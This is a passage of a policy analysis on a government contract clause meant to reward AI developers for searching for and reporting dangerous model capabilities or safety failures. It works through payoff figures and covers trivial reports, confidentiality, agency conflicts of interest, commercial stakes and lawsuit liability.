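| Searches and reports | $9.10 million | $9.10 million | $6.40 million | $6.40 million |
| Never looks | $8.87 million | $8.35 million | $8.70 million | $7.50 million |
| Searches and conceals | $8.47 million | $4.75 million | $8.40 million | $4.40 million |

For the failure, the developer does best by searching and reporting at both detection probabilities, but only with the search payment. Without it, a developer that searched and reported would keep $8.1 million, less than if it never looked. At a 10 percent detection probability, the payment has to exceed $770,000. That is more than the search costs, because a developer that looks also has to pay for a repair it might otherwise have avoided.

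The rule about the fee decision matters as much. If another official took $1 million from the developer's other fees whenever a failure came to light, reporting at 10 percent would go from the best choice to the worst. It would leave the developer with $8.1 million, compared with $8.37 million for concealing the failure and $8.77 million for never looking.

The developer does best by never searching for the capability, even at 50 percent. Larger deductions for concealment would not change this, since a developer that never searched has nothing to conceal. The agency would do better to make reporting cheaper, for example by accepting narrow restrictions, reviewing the evaluation quickly and paying its bills as usual in the meantime. At 10 percent, searching and reporting becomes the best choice only if the restrictions cost less than about $440,000.

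The agency would pay for the search every year, even in years when there was nothing to find. It would also have to accept some uncertainty about the detection probability, which neither side can measure well.

### Trivial reports, advertising and leaks

A developer could overwhelm the agency with minor reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could also use incident reports to distract regulators from real incidents. The clause gives developers little reason to send trivial reports, since it rewards searching for violations, not each report. The agency can let developers record small lapses in their own logs, as DOE does with its contractors. Someone would still have to check those logs, because GAO found DOE contractors classifying noncompliances as suggestions.

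Some developers might report a dangerous capability to advertise their model, boasting that it was so powerful they had to warn the government. Under the clause, a developer would have to restrict the model as soon as it reported, so a false alarm could cost it business. The contract could also bar the developer from citing a report in its marketing until the testers have reproduced the finding. The bar should cover only promotion, so that an honest developer remains free to warn the public.

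A full account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could be dangerous if stolen. The first notice should therefore give the type of danger and the models affected, but not the method. Testers with security clearances could examine the details at the developer's offices. GSA's draft would similarly let contractors withhold source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and trade secrets.

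Keeping a report secret could leave other developers unaware that their models may have the same capability. The agency could send them a general warning without naming the company that reported the capability. To keep the reports confidential, the agency might need an exemption from public records law, like the one for California's reports.

### A customer that wants good news

The officials who bought the AI may not want to hear that it is dangerous. Their program could lose money or miss a deadline, and they may have promised their superiors that it would work. The clause therefore sends reports to a different office, but the head of the agency usually supervises both offices. DOE has the same problem at its nuclear weapons sites.

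Reports could also go to the agency's inspector general, as contractors' fraud disclosures already do. The agency could publish how many reports it received, how many led to restrictions and how long it took to respond. These figures would make it harder for officials to ignore a report, and they would not reveal dangerous details. Neither measure would help much if the government's leaders themselves wanted the system in use quickly.

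### Commercial stakes

A $10 million fee pool is small compared with the value of a leading AI model. Suppose a developer has already found a dangerous capability, and restrictions would cost it $50 million in business. It would gain by reporting the capability only if detection was at least 88 percent likely. The agency could raise the daily deduction, but the developer could then refuse the contract.

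The clause also works in ways that do not depend on the size of the fee. Employees who want to disclose a problem can point to a legal duty, which was one of the government's arguments for compulsory disclosure by contractors in 2008. Testers with guaranteed access make concealment riskier, and a company that hides a problem could lose all its federal business. But a purchasing contract is probably too weak to influence a decision about whether to release a new flagship model, and the government would need a law with larger penalties for that.

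### Lawsuits and the missing indemnity

A contract binds only its parties. The agency can promise not to reduce the developer's fee over a reported failure, but it cannot stop a state from suing or waive the rights of people the AI has injured, and its promise may not bind other federal regulators. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on reports the company chose to publish, so a developer has good reason to worry about how others will use what it discloses.

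Proposals in Congress would mostly leave that risk in place or increase it. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would remove some obstacles to third-party lawsuits against AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would create federal incident reporting and civil penalties but let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Jacobs, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill would override some state AI laws, which an agency cannot do by contract.

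The agency can keep reports confidential and agree that a report is not an admission of fault, but a court could still order the agency to hand the reports over. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while leaving them free to prove the same facts in other ways. The states that passed audit privilege laws in the 1990s did something similar, and EPA thought they had gone too far.

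DOE's contractors face much less of this risk because the government indemnifies them. A contractor that reports a nuclear safety violation mainly has to worry about the fine, its fee and its reputation, so a credit against the fine meaningfully reduces what it stands to lose by reporting.

An AI developer has no comparable indemnity, so its report could help an injured person win a large judgment. In the worked example, a developer with a safety failure and a 10 percent chance of detection gains $230,000 by searching and reporting instead of never looking. If that choice raised its chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by a quarter of a percentage point, the expected cost would be $250,000, which is more than the gain.

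Congress could offer AI developers an indemnity that depends on timely disclosure, a condition that the indemnity for nuclear contractors lacks. Such an indemnity would put taxpayers at risk and could make developers less careful. A DOE contractor's nuclear work at a site is all for the government, but an AI developer may sell the same model to millions of other customers. An indemnity limited to the government's own use would therefore leave the developer exposed to lawsuits from everyone else.
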